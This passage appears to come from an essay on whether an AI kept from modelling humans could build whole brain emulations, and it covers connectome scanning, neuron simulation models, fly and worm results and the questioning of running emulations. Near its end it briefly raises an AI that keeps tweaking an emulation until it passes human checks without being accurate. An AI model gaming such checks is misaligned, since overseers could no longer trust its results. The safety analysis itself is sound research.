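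Microscope time is harder to reduce with software, so some researchers are trying to replace the electron microscope. In expansion microscopy, they soak tissue in a gel that swells and spreads the tissue's parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. They can also use fluorescent labels to mark chosen molecules, which heavy-metal stains cannot do. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues wrote that light-based methods were advancing rapidly, but that electron microscopy had been the most successful for densely packed brain tissue. Rao's *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) lists a talk by Logan Collins on combining expansion with X-rays to map the human brain.

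Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes Connectome-seq, which maps connections between neurons without imaging them. Each neuron receives its own RNA "barcode", and proteins carry copies of it to the neuron's synapses. The researchers then isolate the synapses and read the barcodes. Two barcodes found together mean that their neurons were connected. The researchers have mapped over 1,000 neurons in a mouse this way and hope to map the whole mouse brain. The method presumably needs living neurons to carry the barcodes, which would make it hard to use on a person. It also shows which neurons are connected but not the size or shape of their synapses.

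Current tools can reconstruct the neural circuits in a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. The main obstacles to reconstructing a whole human brain are cost and machinery. A powerful AI would be most useful for inventing a much faster scanner.

### Training on animals, scanning people

Healthy human brain tissue is hard to get because doctors rarely take brain biopsies except to examine or remove tumours. Developers would therefore want to train segmentation networks on animals even if safety weren't a concern. If they freeze a network's weights after training, the network won't retain any information about a woman when they run it on her brain tissue. The resulting connectome does contain information about her, but it is a file that the developers can keep away from any other AI.

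Whether this would work depends on how well the tools transfer. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes one proofreading tool that works on both the MICrONS mouse data and the human H01 data. The two projects used different kinds of electron microscope and different software, but both produced three-dimensional meshes of cell surfaces, which NEURD takes as input. This is encouraging, but other software has already processed the raw human images by the time NEURD receives a mesh, so the result doesn't show whether a network that learned to segment mouse images can also segment human ones.

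Raw images might transfer less well, partly because of how the tissue was treated. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* notes that the blood vessels in H01 have collapsed and that the ends of some glial cells next to them have swollen. Human cortex also differs from mouse cortex. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found nearly ten times fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than in mouse association cortex. A network trained on mouse tissue might need some human examples, but they would be examples of membranes and vessels.

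The rules for cleaning up a map may transfer less well than the networks do. In most of their analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections with fewer than five synapses, because isolated detections are often false and strong connections are more consistent from fly to fly. In H01, over 96% of connections have only one synapse, but that figure comes from uncorrected data and probably understates the strength of connections. A human neuron whose axon the team corrected by hand provides a better check. The axon reached 397 partners, and the fly rule would delete its connections to 387 of them, which each received between one and four synapses.

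Someone has to notice that the rule is wrong for human cortex and choose another one. That takes knowledge of human neurons, which a biophysical model can supply.

### Scanning as a physics problem

In the 2021 debate that Bensinger published, Garrabrant illustrated the idea of a science-only AI with what he called a silly plan. The AI would turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent scanning technology, and people would then run a literal HCH, an imagined setup in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies. He thought the problem of building a quantum computer could plausibly be turned into mathematical questions, but he didn't know how to do the same for a brain scanner. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher in the audience, said the brain-scanning idea was helpful but did not fully convince him.

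Hobson had pointed out that methods such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, work on problems that unlimited computing power could solve by brute force. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program can score millions of its own games without human input. Training an AI to invent brain scanners this way would require a similar score for scans. Hobson's suggested goal of getting as much information as possible out of an arbitrary lump of biochemicals resembles such a score, but he immediately added that he meant information of "a specific certain kind", not thermal noise.

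The addition is necessary because nearly all the information in a brain is useless, and an AI rewarded for every bit would have no reason to focus on synapses. A cubic millimetre of brain contains roughly $2.5\times10^{19}$ water molecules. Recording one bit about each would take about two thousand times as much storage as the H01 dataset, and the molecules would have moved long before anyone could use the record.

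One could instead count only features that would stay the same for a day in the living brain. This criterion excludes thermal noise without mentioning minds, but it also rewards the AI for recording the exact course of the 230 millimetres of blood vessel in H01, and it might exclude a memory from the past hour. The extra detail would do no harm if storage were unlimited, but a scanner that has to handle a million cubic millimetres must leave some detail out.

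A more promising option is to score the AI on prediction. Experimenters could keep a slice of mouse brain alive, stimulate it, record how its neurons fire, and then scan it. The AI would score well if a standard simulator could use its scan to reproduce the recordings. The objective refers only to tissue and electricity, it requires no human data, and a computer can calculate the score. In terms of mutual information, the scan would have to be informative about the firing of neurons, which takes the place of the person's verdict that served as $Y$ for the approval predictor.

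Even so, someone has to decide how accurate the prediction must be and over what period. An error that barely changes one second of firing, and so barely changes the score, might still erase a memory. If the period is a week, the simulator also needs rules for how synapses change, which are part of functionalization.

The simplest solution may be for the operators to give the AI a list of features, such as every synapse, its size and its receptors, and ask for a machine that measures them in any tissue. This is an ordinary engineering problem, which the AI can solve without knowing why anyone wants the measurements, much as a company can build a good camera without knowing what its customers will photograph. The list depends on a theory of which parts of a brain matter for memory and thought, but the operators can keep that theory from the AI.

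Hobson's objective can therefore avoid mentioning minds only if people have already made some decisions about them. The scanning-as-physics argument works well for an AI that builds instruments to a specification, but less well for one that has to discover what the specification should be.

### Choosing what to preserve and measure

Current connectomes leave out a lot. FlyWire includes only chemical synapses, because the images are not sharp enough to identify electrical ones, where current passes directly between cells. Software predicted from the images which of six neurotransmitters each neuron releases. Dorkenwald and colleagues assume one per neuron, although some fly neurons release more than one. They treat the number of synapses in a connection as a guide to its strength. They also leave open whether the neuron is the right unit, since some large fly neurons have compartments that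 work partly independently.

The physicist Richard Jones argues that the location and connectivity of neurons are necessary but "far from sufficient" to specify the informational state of a brain, because biological computation happens in molecules and is partly random. The economist Robin Hanson responds in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that randomness is easy to simulate, and that most people who think emulation is possible already expect scans to need a lot of chemical as well as spatial detail. He adds that, by the same argument, nobody could emulate a bone or a lung without measuring every molecule, and that engineers have already emulated some of the brain's input and output systems.

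Hanson's reply is fair about feasibility, but it leaves open which chemicals to measure. The choice matters early, because a laboratory can't stain a brain for a receptor that an earlier treatment washed out. Unless an AI preserves and records everything, which would take enormous resources, someone needs a theory to decide which chemicals to measure.

The fly data also suggest that the usual accuracy checks may miss the details most important for emulation. When researchers compared FlyWire with an earlier partial map of another fly's brain, the numbers of each cell type and the strong connections largely agreed, but the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells, varied a great deal. Agreement between animals is reassuring for research on flies in general, but the differences probably matter more for copying one individual, since some may reflect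 what that animal has learned. Researchers can't distinguish those differences from mapping errors by comparing the map with one of another brain.

Byrnes later expressed stronger doubts in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He distinguishes uploading that relies on reverse-engineering the brain from uploading that does not, and is pessimistic about the second. If he is right, Sandberg's hoped-for approach of copying a brain without understanding it will not work, and whoever builds the emulation must first learn what the brain's circuits are for. An AI that did this for the human cortex would be learning how people think, even if its developers didn't describe the project that way.

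Deciding what to measure probably requires a more modest theory than that. The theory has to cover how a synapse stores a change and which molecules keep the change in place. These are questions in cell biology that researchers can largely study in mice. They could teach some mice that a tone comes before a shock, leave others untrained, scan all the brains, and ask someone who has only the scans to identify the trained animals. If that person succeeded, the scans would have preserved at least part of one memory. This would be weaker evidence that a scan could preserve a person's memory of a conversation, which may depend on features of human cortex that mice lack. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found one human neuron that made 53 synapses on a single partner, and nobody yet knows what such strong connections do.

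## Simulating a reconstructed brain

A complete and correct connectome of one woman's brain would list her neurons and synapses, but it would not change over time. To simulate her brain's activity, a laboratory would also need a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs and a computer to apply that rule to every neuron, often thousands of times per simulated second. A program that computes activity from explicit equations for neurons and synapses is called a mechanistic simulation.

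### From wiring to activity

One of the simplest rules is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

$$\tau\frac{dV}{dt}=-(V-V_{\text{rest}})+R\,I(t)$$

$V$ is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and $dV/dt$ is how fast it changes. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls $V$ back towards $V_{\text{rest}}$, the voltage the neuron settles at when it has no input. $I(t)$ is the current arriving from other neurons, and the membrane's resistance $R$ converts it into a voltage. The time constant $\tau$ sets how slowly the neuron reacts. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets $V$.

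A neuron might rest at −70 millivolts, fire at −50, reset to −70 and have a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If a steady input contributes 15 millivolts, the voltage rises towards −55 and the neuron never fires. If the input doubles to 30 millivolts, the voltage rises towards −40 and crosses the threshold after $20\ln 3\approx 22$ milliseconds. The neuron then resets and repeats the cycle, firing about 45 times per second.

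The connectome enters through the input. For neuron $i$, a simple version is

$$R\,I_i(t)=W\sum_j \sigma_j\,n_{ij}\,s_j(t)$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, which the connectome provides. The sign $\sigma_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites its targets and $-1$ if it inhibits them. Each time $j$ fires, $s_j(t)$ rises briefly and fades. $W$ is the effect of a single synapse in millivolts. Neither equation has a term for what the woman wants or believes.

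The Hodgkin–Huxley model replaces the threshold rule with the ion channels that produce a spike:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=-g_{\text{Na}}m^3h(V-E_{\text{Na}})-g_{\text{K}}n^4(V-E_{\text{K}})-g_{\text{L}}(V-E_{\text{L}})+I(t)$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The next three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. Each $g$ is a maximum conductance, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, because the gates respond to voltage. The model reproduces the shape of a spike as well as its timing. Unlike the simpler model, it can also represent a drug that blocks sodium channels, by lowering $g_{\text{Na}}$.

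Both versions treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides it into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring segments. A branch can then produce a local spike that never reaches the cell body. Detailed models can have thousands of compartments, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that two to five are probably enough in many situations.

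The extra detail requires much more computation. In figures that Sandberg and Bostrom take from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, integrate-and-fire needs about 5 arithmetic operations per neuron per millisecond and Hodgkin–Huxley about 1,200. Izhikevich's own model needs 13, yet it reproduces 21 features of how neurons fire, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. It copies the firing patterns without representing the channels, which may be fine for running an emulation but is less useful for studying a drug.

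### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the levels of detail that John Fiala, a neuroscientist, introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. From level 4 downwards, each level generally adds to the one above it. The last column gives their estimate of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the simulation tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
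| 1 | High-level information processing | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons and states of synapses | $10^{18}$ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments | $10^{22}$ |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | $10^{25}$ |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | $10^{26}$ |
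| 8 | States of protein complexes | $10^{27}$ |
| 9 | Locations of complexes within the cell | $10^{30}$ |
| 10 | Single molecules | $10^{43}$ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate |

In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and that a full emulation would probably need level 6 or finer.

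All of these guesses assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that details below some level don't affect what happens above it. Computers have this property, since one can emulate a chip's logic without simulating its electric currents, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains are like turbulence, a simulation that omits the finer details will diverge from the brain's actual causal processes, and whole brain emulation is infeasible. One discouraging sign is that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's sensory decision.

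The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats the right level as an open empirical question. It concentrates on the electrical activity of single neurons, their synapses, and molecular labels that distinguish cell and synapse types, which falls roughly between levels 4 and 6. It more or less rules out simulating atoms, because such simulations typically cover less than a few millionths of a second, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open.

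The choice of level also matters for the no-human-models restriction. Sandberg and Bostrom note that fine-grained simulations need huge amounts of simple data, such as the positions of molecules, while the coarsest need less data but very complex information, including the content of mental processes. A level 1 emulation of the woman would be a psychological model. An AI with plenty of computing power can simulate her at level 5 without any information about her mind, but one with too little has a reason to look for shortcuts at coarser levels, where the descriptions become psychological. Limiting an AI's computing power for safety could therefore make the restriction harder to keep.

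### Parameters that the scan leaves out

The connectome supplies $n_{ij}$ but not thresholds, resting voltages or time constants, nor how strong each synapse is or how its strength changes with use. Modellers can assume these values, measure them separately or fit them by adjusting them until the simulation matches some data.

Some of these values can be measured separately. In a study that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls a landmark, Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from neurons in slices of mouse cortex and then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength, so a good scan may reveal strength indirectly. Other values depend on molecules that ordinary electron microscopy doesn't show.

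A different problem with fitting is that many sets of values can match the same data. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and both connect to a third neuron. If A adds 5 millivolts and B subtracts 3, the third neuron receives 2. It also receives 2 if A adds 9 and B subtracts 7. No recording of normal activity can distinguish the two circuits, but if an experimenter silences B, the third neuron receives 5 in one case and 9 in the other. Researchers can do this in flies and mice by using light to switch off genetically modified neurons, but they can't currently do it in living people.

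How much a simulation captures about behaviour depends on the data modellers fit it to. The most impersonal option is the physiology of single cells. Druckmann and colleagues (2007) generated many candidate sets of values for a neuron model, scored each on features such as spike rate and spike shape, and bred new candidates from the best. Researchers can run similar experiments on human cells by keeping brain tissue alive for a while after surgery and injecting current into its neurons. The results show how the neurons respond to current but almost nothing about how the person they came from behaves.

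A simulated network can be wrong even if its individual cells are accurate. The Blue Brain Project, which set out to model mammalian brains in biological detail, fitted its simulated neurons to laboratory recordings. It then assembled them into a model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project had no connectome, so it inferred connections from where simulated branches came close together, then pruned them to match known densities. The simulated activity resembled recordings from animals, but this is weak evidence that the mechanism is right, because different circuits can produce similar activity, as the two circuits above do.

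Modellers can instead fit the recorded activity of many neurons at once. At the Allen Institute in Seattle, Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted the connections layer by layer until the firing matched recordings from live mice. A later study found that the model's electrical currents did not match recordings, which showed that the model had reproduced many of the firing rates with some of the wrong causes. The researchers improved the match by changing connection weights and adding feedback from other areas.

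The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes experiments on surgical patients in which single neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded selectively to the meanings of words, and other experiments in which neural activity before speech reflected the structure of the upcoming word. A human emulation fitted to population recordings like these would match voltages that carry information about what someone was about to say.

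The remaining option is to fit the simulation to behaviour or to performance on a task, which puts a description of behaviour directly into the procedure. Cowley and colleagues (2024) did this for flies. They filmed 459 pairs during courtship, recorded how the males moved and sang, and silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in each condition. They then trained a network with one unit for each type, switching off the matching unit whenever the data came from a fly with that type silenced. Although they trained the network only on behaviour, its units had a 35% correlation with real neural responses. Doing the same with people would mean training the system on what people do, which is what the restriction is meant to prevent.

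### What the fly models achieved

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the whole adult fly brain almost entirely from its wiring. They took the connections among over 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, treated each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory according to its predicted neurotransmitter, and simulated the network with leaky integrate-and-fire equations. The model neurons were inactive without input, and the model left out electrical synapses and most of the effects of chemicals such as dopamine.

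They fitted only one value, $W$, the effect of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube reached about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated and silenced various neurons in the simulation and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. One new finding was that a poorly understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

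This is strong evidence that wiring and signs determine a lot of what a circuit does. It is weaker evidence about whole brains, because the tests concentrated on the well-studied circuits for feeding and antennal grooming, and the one fitted value came from the feeding circuit. Shiu co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so its favourable account of his model is not independent. The report does mention a companion study in which the model helped identify how flies stop walking in different situations.

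Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) had the wiring of only part of the fly's visual system, but because the system repeats the same circuit in each column, they could extend the wiring to about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. They then trained the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point in clips from an animated film. This training set the time constants, resting voltages and a synapse strength for each pair of connected cell types, among other values. Afterward, the simulated neurons had several properties that earlier experiments had found in real ones. For example, the T4 and T5 cell types responded to particular directions of motion. The agreement depended heavily on correct wiring and synapse signs, so using H01's synapse labels uncorrected is risky.

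The task Lappalainen and colleagues chose is a problem in optics, and a science-only AI could use the same task for the early stages of human vision without learning anything about people's choices. An impersonal task for the prefrontal cortex would be much harder to find. A developer would have to say what people use that area for, which would involve planning, judgement or conversation.

Other groups have built simulated bodies for such models. NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 65 body segments, walks and grooms, and a 2024 version uses Lappalainen's network as part of its vision to follow other flies. A separate virtual fly by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) walks and flies, but an artificial neural network trained partly to imitate the paths of real flies controls it. A convincing walk is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is correct, because the walk may come mostly from the body's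 physics and the trained controller. Evaluating the brain model requires knowing which parts came from the connectome and how scrambling the wiring changes the behavior.

### Simulations at human scale

Computers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on Japan's K supercomputer, 578 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues simulated up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses in their Digital Twin Brain, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors at 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

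Neither emulates a particular person's brain. Lu's team estimated connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each containing a huge number of neurons. Their synapse count is also low, since the neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* classes projects like these as feasibility studies. It argues that recording every neuron in a human brain at once will probably never be possible, so the parameters for a human emulation will have to come mostly from the brain's structure. The plan is to learn how structure and molecules determine function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply the result to larger brains. Memory and the speed of communication between processors now limit simulations more than processing power does. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain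 simulation* says human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

The plan suits the no-human-models restriction quite well, because an AI could learn from mice how a synapse's size and receptors determine its strength, without any recordings of people thinking.

The Digital Twin Brain shows how easily a project can leave this path. Lu and colleagues tuned it to brain scans of people who were evaluating images, then trained it to predict the participants' emotional ratings of the images. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.655. It is built from spiking neurons with four kinds of receptor, but a system that predicts people's emotional ratings contains a human model on any reasonable definition. It contains one because the researchers used the ratings as the training target, not because of its equations.

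### Checking a human emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that testing whether an emulation of the woman is correct takes some understanding of the brain, even if building one takes little. They list several standards of success. A "functional" emulation produces basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" one shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" one resembles the original brain more than it resembles any other. A stricter standard is a personalised Turing test, which the emulation passes if people who know the woman cannot tell its answers from hers.

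Some checks come before any of these. They require no human data, and an AI could do them alone. Researchers can generate artificial brain tissue with known wiring, run it through the reconstruction software and see whether the software recovers the wiring. They can also simulate a small circuit in as much detail as possible, then remove details until its behaviour changes.

Physiological tests compare the emulation's activity with recordings. An exact match is unrealistic, because small errors grow and the same brain never responds identically twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting differences smaller than the brain's own variability. ZAPBench, a benchmark based on a larval zebrafish, gives models 10 seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons and scores them on how well they predict the next 30 seconds.

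Nothing comparable exists for humans. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a modern probe in a surgical patient can follow up to about 100 neurons at a time, fewer than one in 800 million of the brain's neurons, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Such recordings could show that the emulation fires at normal rates, sleeps and wakes, but they could hardly show that it is this woman and not somebody else, because an emulation with scrambled memories might still have healthy sleep.

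That leaves conversation, memory and personality. A good conversation proves little, since a chatbot trained on the woman's diary could also produce one. Memory tests can be much stricter. Suppose that some weeks before her death the woman learns 20 arbitrary associations, each with two possible answers, and the laboratory seals the list in an envelope. An imitation that has never seen the list has about a one in a million chance ($1/2^{20}$) of getting every answer right. If the emulation succeeds, her memories of the list must have survived the scan. If it fails, the scan may have missed something, the emulated synapses may have the wrong parameters, or she may have forgotten the list before she died.

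Personality is harder to test because scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so nobody can question the original alongside the copy. The laboratory would have to question her beforehand. It could ask her the same questions twice, a month apart, and then check whether the emulation's answers differ from hers by more than her two sets of answers differ from each other. This applies Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance for natural variation to character. Some early failures might not come from errors in the emulation, since Sandberg and Bostrom expect that new emulations may need time to learn to use an unfamiliar simulated body.

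People can run these tests without the AI. An experimenter can open the envelope, and the woman's brother can talk to the emulation about their childhood. The AI doesn't need to see the questions, the answers or the results.

Repairing a failed emulation is a bigger problem. If the emulation fails to recognise her brother, someone has to work out which of perhaps a quadrillion synapses is at fault, which is the kind of job developers would want to give the AI. If they tell it only whether each version passed, each verdict gives it at most 1 bit of information about people. But an AI that keeps adjusting parameters until a version passes is still fitting them to behaviour, only more slowly than Cowley and colleagues did with flies. It may also find versions that satisfy the brother without being accurate, the same concern that Kumar and Garrabrant raise about audits.

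It would be safer for human neuroscientists to translate each failure into physiological terms before describing it to the AI. "She doesn't recognise her brother" might become "synapses in this region lose their strength too quickly", which the AI could investigate in mice. People probably couldn't do this reliably, since it requires much of the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Every failed version might also be a person in distress, which limits how many attempts anyone should make.

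### Growing a brain without a scan

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a short online essay, proposes simulating the growth of a nervous system from the start, without a connectome. Its author calls the idea very speculative and claims no expertise. An AI would use chemistry simulations to build models of proteins, then use these to model the structures inside cells, and then whole cells. At each stage it would check the simulation against real data and train a model to imitate it with less computation. Finally, it would let simulated cells divide, move and connect as they do in an embryo.

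The argument for simulating a brain's development is that any useful emulation has to be able to learn, so it must already simulate how adult neurons form and remove connections, and simulating their growth from the beginning might not be much harder. A simulation built from proteins also has far fewer values to fit than one that treats every neuron separately, because millions of identical proteins share the same parameters. However, the work starts around level 7 of the ladder or below, where a human brain needs at least $10^{26}$ operations per second, and the simulation would have to cover years of development. Less demanding models are supposed to avoid needing that much computation, but nobody has built one of a complete human neuron. The author doesn't expect the project to overtake ordinary AI development unless the latter is paused for a long time.

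A commenter on the essay doubts that it would help with safety at all, because a simulated human who can copy and modify itself may not stay human-like for long. The commenter also suggests working on medical problems harder than protein folding but easier than simulating an organ.

This method would produce a new individual with no memories, not a copy of an existing person. The sealed envelope and the brother would therefore be useless as tests, and the best available check would be whether the result developed like a human child. The AI would not need a scan of any person's whole brain, living or dead, and it could treat most of the work as chemistry. But a simulated infant would need someone to talk to it and look after it for years, and an AI that did this would have to understand children.

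## Whether a model of neurons is a model of a mind

The equations that simulate the woman's brain have no terms for her desires or beliefs, but she has both, so a correct simulation would presumably behave as though it had them too. Whether an AI that builds the simulation has modelled her mind depends on how much it can learn about her thoughts from her neurons and what it can do with the running simulation.

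### Three levels of description

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr (1982) argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires describing it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level is the computation, meaning what the machine works out and why. A cash register adds because addition fits our rules for combining prices, such as the rule that the order of the goods doesn't change the bill. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the machine represents its inputs and outputs. The register might use decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying when needed. The bottom level is the implementation, the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm with completely different parts.

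Marr places synapses and nerve impulses at the bottom level, so a biophysical model describes the implementation. A psychological model belongs to the upper two levels. Saying that the woman wants water describes what some of her brain's activity is for, and saying that she compares two glasses before choosing one describes a procedure.

Knowing one level doesn't automatically give you the others. Marr and Poggio had earlier listed four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* and called them "nearly independent". In his book, Marr calls the three levels loosely coupled, since the available hardware affects which algorithms are practical. He also thinks it pointless to study the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, through the transistors of the computer that runs it, because doing so is too difficult.

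Under the separation argument, this applies to emulation, so an AI could correctly describe the woman's brain at the level of neurons and synapses and still be unable to say what she believes or what she will do. For example, Marr expects a neural network with two stable states to be part of the explanation for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. An AI that simulated a viewer's neurons might find both states and the switching between them without discovering that the viewer was looking at a drawing of a cube.

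### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data about an implementation would let researchers work out the levels above it. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, producing a connectome of the chip. A simulator based on this map computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old video games.

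Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and analysed the chip as they would a brain. Because engineers know how the chip works, Jonas and Kording could check their results, which they couldn't do with a brain. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then adds numbers or moves them between small stores called registers.

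They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. These transistors perform small general jobs, such as one step of an addition, so even one that affects only Donkey Kong isn't specific to that game.

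Other methods were similarly misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over parts of the chip had rhythms that looked much like brain rhythms but were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between parts correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

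They did somewhat better when they reduced all the activity to six patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods produced anything like the engineers' account of registers, adders and instructions.

This is good evidence for the separation argument, because missing data can't explain the failure. But it covers only particular methods, applied to one chip while it started three games. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and they expect newer methods to give some additional insight. The adders are in the wiring, so a sufficiently capable AI could presumably use that information.

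They also point out that anyone who had the right guess about how a system is organised could test it fairly easily. This is a reason to prefer a science-only AI to one trained on human writing. An AI that has read a million novels already has plenty of guesses about jealousy, and it could look for activity in the woman's brain that fits them. A science-only AI would first have to come up with the idea of jealousy.

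### What a worm's wiring predicts

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the original diagram combined sections from five animals and listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 electrical connections. Researchers have since mapped many more worms, but *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) states that the functions of many of the neurons are still unknown.

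Models can reproduce parts of the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls. Signals pass from its neurons to its body but not back, and it does not yet follow chemical trails, seek a preferred temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. BAAIWorm, from 2024, reproduces a realistic zigzag crawl. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control movement, with input from over 100 others, and sets the model's parameters using whole-brain recordings. The model reproduces worms' seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing. Learned predictors, which don't need the wiring, can forecast a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds.

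In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the wiring much more directly. They held 113 worms still, activated one neuron at a time, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head, and compared the responses with those of a biophysical model based on the connectome.

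Pairs of neurons for which the model predicted strong responses did tend to respond more, but across all pairs its predictions of response size were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response. When the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each known connection to their measurements, the match improved but was still poor. One reason is that worm neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with, sometimes taking effect in under a second, and a wiring diagram doesn't show this signalling. The wiring predicted responses somewhat better, though still badly, in mutant worms with a defect in this signalling.

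The separation argument concerns a *correct* low-level description. Nobody has one for a worm, so the worm can't prove that a model of neurons isn't a model of behaviour. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes a simulation based on a connectome as "a twin of the wiring" that runs on assumed dynamics and leaves out the brain's changing chemistry. The worm therefore shows that a connectome falls well short of a biophysical model. The microprocessor is the better test of whether a biophysical model falls short of a psychological one.

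Randi and colleagues also found that the responses they measured when they stimulated neurons predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring-based models did. Anyone with a working emulation of a person could likewise learn what its neurons would do by stimulating them and recording the results, rather than by reasoning from anatomy.

### Questioning a running emulation

An operator with a working emulation of the woman can learn what she thinks by asking the emulation, without having to interpret her synapses. He can also do things to it that he could never do to a living woman. He can save its state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask again in different words. He can run a thousand copies at once and ask each a different question, or switch off part of the simulated brain and see which answers change.

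Suppose he wants her to reveal a password, and each way of asking has a 1% chance of working. With the living woman he would get a few attempts before she became suspicious. The emulation doesn't remember earlier attempts once he has restored it, so he can try 500 wordings. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%$$

If the emulation is deterministic, a wording that works once will work again whenever he starts from the same state. He has no theory of why it works and has never looked at a neuron. Marr complained that with many early AI programs, the only way to find out how they would handle a particular case was to run them, but running the program is enough for someone who has it.

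The operator can then build a model that doesn't need the emulation. He records thousands of questions and answers, trains a predictor on them, and uses it to choose what to ask next. He ends up with a psychological model of the woman that could run on a laptop.

People can learn to predict a system's behavior without understanding its mechanism. Someone who plays Donkey Kong for an evening learns what the barrels will do without knowing anything about transistors, and we all learn to predict other people to some extent without neuroscience. Jonas and Kording could do anything they liked to their simulated chip and still didn't understand it, but they were looking for the mechanism. Their simulator was also too slow to play the games for any reasonable length of time, so they could not see how the chip responded to a player.

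So the separation argument and the argument from questioning are compatible. Working upwards from neurons to a mind is hard, and an operator who can question the emulation doesn't have to do it. But the operator can't question a simulated piece of cortex the size of H01, or an emulation whose parameters are so wrong that it never wakes up.

### Models that start from behaviour

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes a human model built from behavioural data alone, with no equations for neurons. The model is a large language model trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalised to new cover stories, changes to the structure of a task, and kinds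 of task that were not in its training data.

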